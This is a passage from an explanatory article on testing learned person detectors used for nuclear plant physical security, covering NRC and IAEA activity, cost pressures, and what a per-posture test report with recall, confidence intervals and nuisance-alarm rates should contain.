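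Cost is a major reason for the interest in such software. In slides from April 2026, Sandia National Laboratories (2026) says that physical security ranks high among the operating costs of nuclear plants and that US plants are looking for cheaper methods. Its stated aim is a combined sensor system with reliable detection and few nuisance alarms. Horowitz's presentation at the same meeting was about a topical report, which the NRC can review once so that many plants can rely on it. If the NRC approves one for DMA, such software could spread quickly.

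Savings need not reduce security, and better software may well improve it. But a site that adds a detector to its existing sensors takes a smaller risk than one that removes sensors or guards because the detector seems good enough. The second site relies more on the software and has fewer other layers to catch anyone the software misses.

Regulators' recent work on AI has mostly concerned matters other than missed detections. The NRC's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* (2025) is about the agency's own use of AI. In May 2026 the NRC sought a contractor to study AI in power plants, but according to Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* (2026), the contract is about cybersecurity risks and gaps in the existing guidance. Cybersecurity protects a detector from tampering, but it doesn't help when a detector works as designed and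 still misses a crawling person.

The NRC also held a public workshop on 15 September 2026, covering regulatory and technical questions about AI across the nuclear sector. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) is part of the agency's nuclear energy series, not its security series. Neither body appears to have published a required minimum detection rate for learned person detectors at nuclear sites, or a list of postures to test them on.

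A Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) report on AI for international nuclear security raises a more practical possibility, an integrated testbed. If shared, it could give several countries access to the same recordings of staged approaches, which would be expensive for each site to make alone. Each site would still need its own tests, because local vegetation, lighting and camera positions affect the results.

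The NRC already tests sites as whole systems, and it reports to Congress on these security response evaluations at power plants and at fuel facilities with the most sensitive material. Such exercises can reveal a failure that no component test would find, such as a correct alarm that reaches the guards too late. But an exercise involves too few approaches to give a reliable miss rate for each posture, so a site also needs component tests.

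The agency is also changing how it inspects security. On 3 April 2026 its commissioners voted to concentrate inspections on a plant's overall security performance instead of a list of separate requirements, using about half the previous resources (NRC, 2026). Watching a system perform is a better way to evaluate learned software than checking its features, since two detectors with the same specification can differ greatly in how well they detect people who crawl. With half the resources, however, inspectors may have less time to watch. Lyman (2026), who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, criticizes the agency's current approach to security in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*.

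### A test report that a site could ask for

Until regulators set a standard, a site can make detailed results a condition of purchase. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting recall separately for each important group of postures, with the number of examples and a confidence interval. They also suggest breaking the results down by the person's height in the image and how much of the person is hidden. Some test collections already have suitable labels. In the disaster pictures from *UAV-Enhanced Combination to Application* (2024), for example, people are labelled as bent, kneeling, lying, sitting or upright, and many of these people are partly hidden.

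For an alarm system, the table should count whole approaches instead of frames. It might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Type of approach | Approaches | Alarms | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking, in full view | 100 | 98 | 98% | 93% to 99.8% |
| Crouching, in full view | 60 | 54 | 90% | 79% to 96% |
| Crawling, in full view | 60 | 45 | 75% | 62% to 85% |
| Crawling, partly hidden | 20 | 12 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
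| Behind a large carried object | 10 | 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |

Overall recall of 88% hides the poor results for crawling. In the last row, the system detected all ten approaches with carried objects, but the interval is also consistent with a miss rate of nearly a third, so carried objects need more tests before anyone concludes that the system detects them reliably. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate for one posture is below 5%, a site needs 59 independent approaches without a miss.

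The test report should include the number of people, days and places involved, because repeated crawls by one volunteer are not independent. It should also disclose whether the manufacturer trained the detector on footage of the same people or site. Human reviewers should label the postures, since software that has trouble locating a kneeling worker's joints can't be relied on to label his posture.

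The report should give both recall and the number of nuisance alarms per camera per day, along with the weather and season. The system must run with the same threshold and filters in both tests. Otherwise the manufacturer could measure recall at a sensitive setting and nuisance alarms at a less sensitive one, and no site could get both results with the same settings. The test also has to last long enough to include the conditions that cause most of the alarms, because results from two calm weeks in summer are a poor guide to a stormy winter.

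If the system filters alarms, the report should record how many approaches set off a sensor, how many of those alarms the software passed on, and how many the operator recognized. In the earlier example, these counts would show that the fence sensor had responded to most of the crawlers and that the filter had removed the alarms. A site can keep the suppressed alarms and have someone review a sample, which will reveal some errors. But real intruders are so rare that a sample from ordinary operation will probably contain none, so only staged approaches can show how often the filter suppresses an alarm caused by an intruder.

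A software update can improve recall on one posture and worsen it on another, so test results apply only to the version tested. The site should keep a fixed set of recorded approaches to run after every update. It should also repeat some live approaches, because recordings can't show how the new version interacts with the other sensors.

The detailed table should stay confidential, since an intruder could use it to choose an approach. A manufacturer can publish the test method, the number of approaches and the nuisance alarm rate, while the site and its regulator receive the results for each posture.
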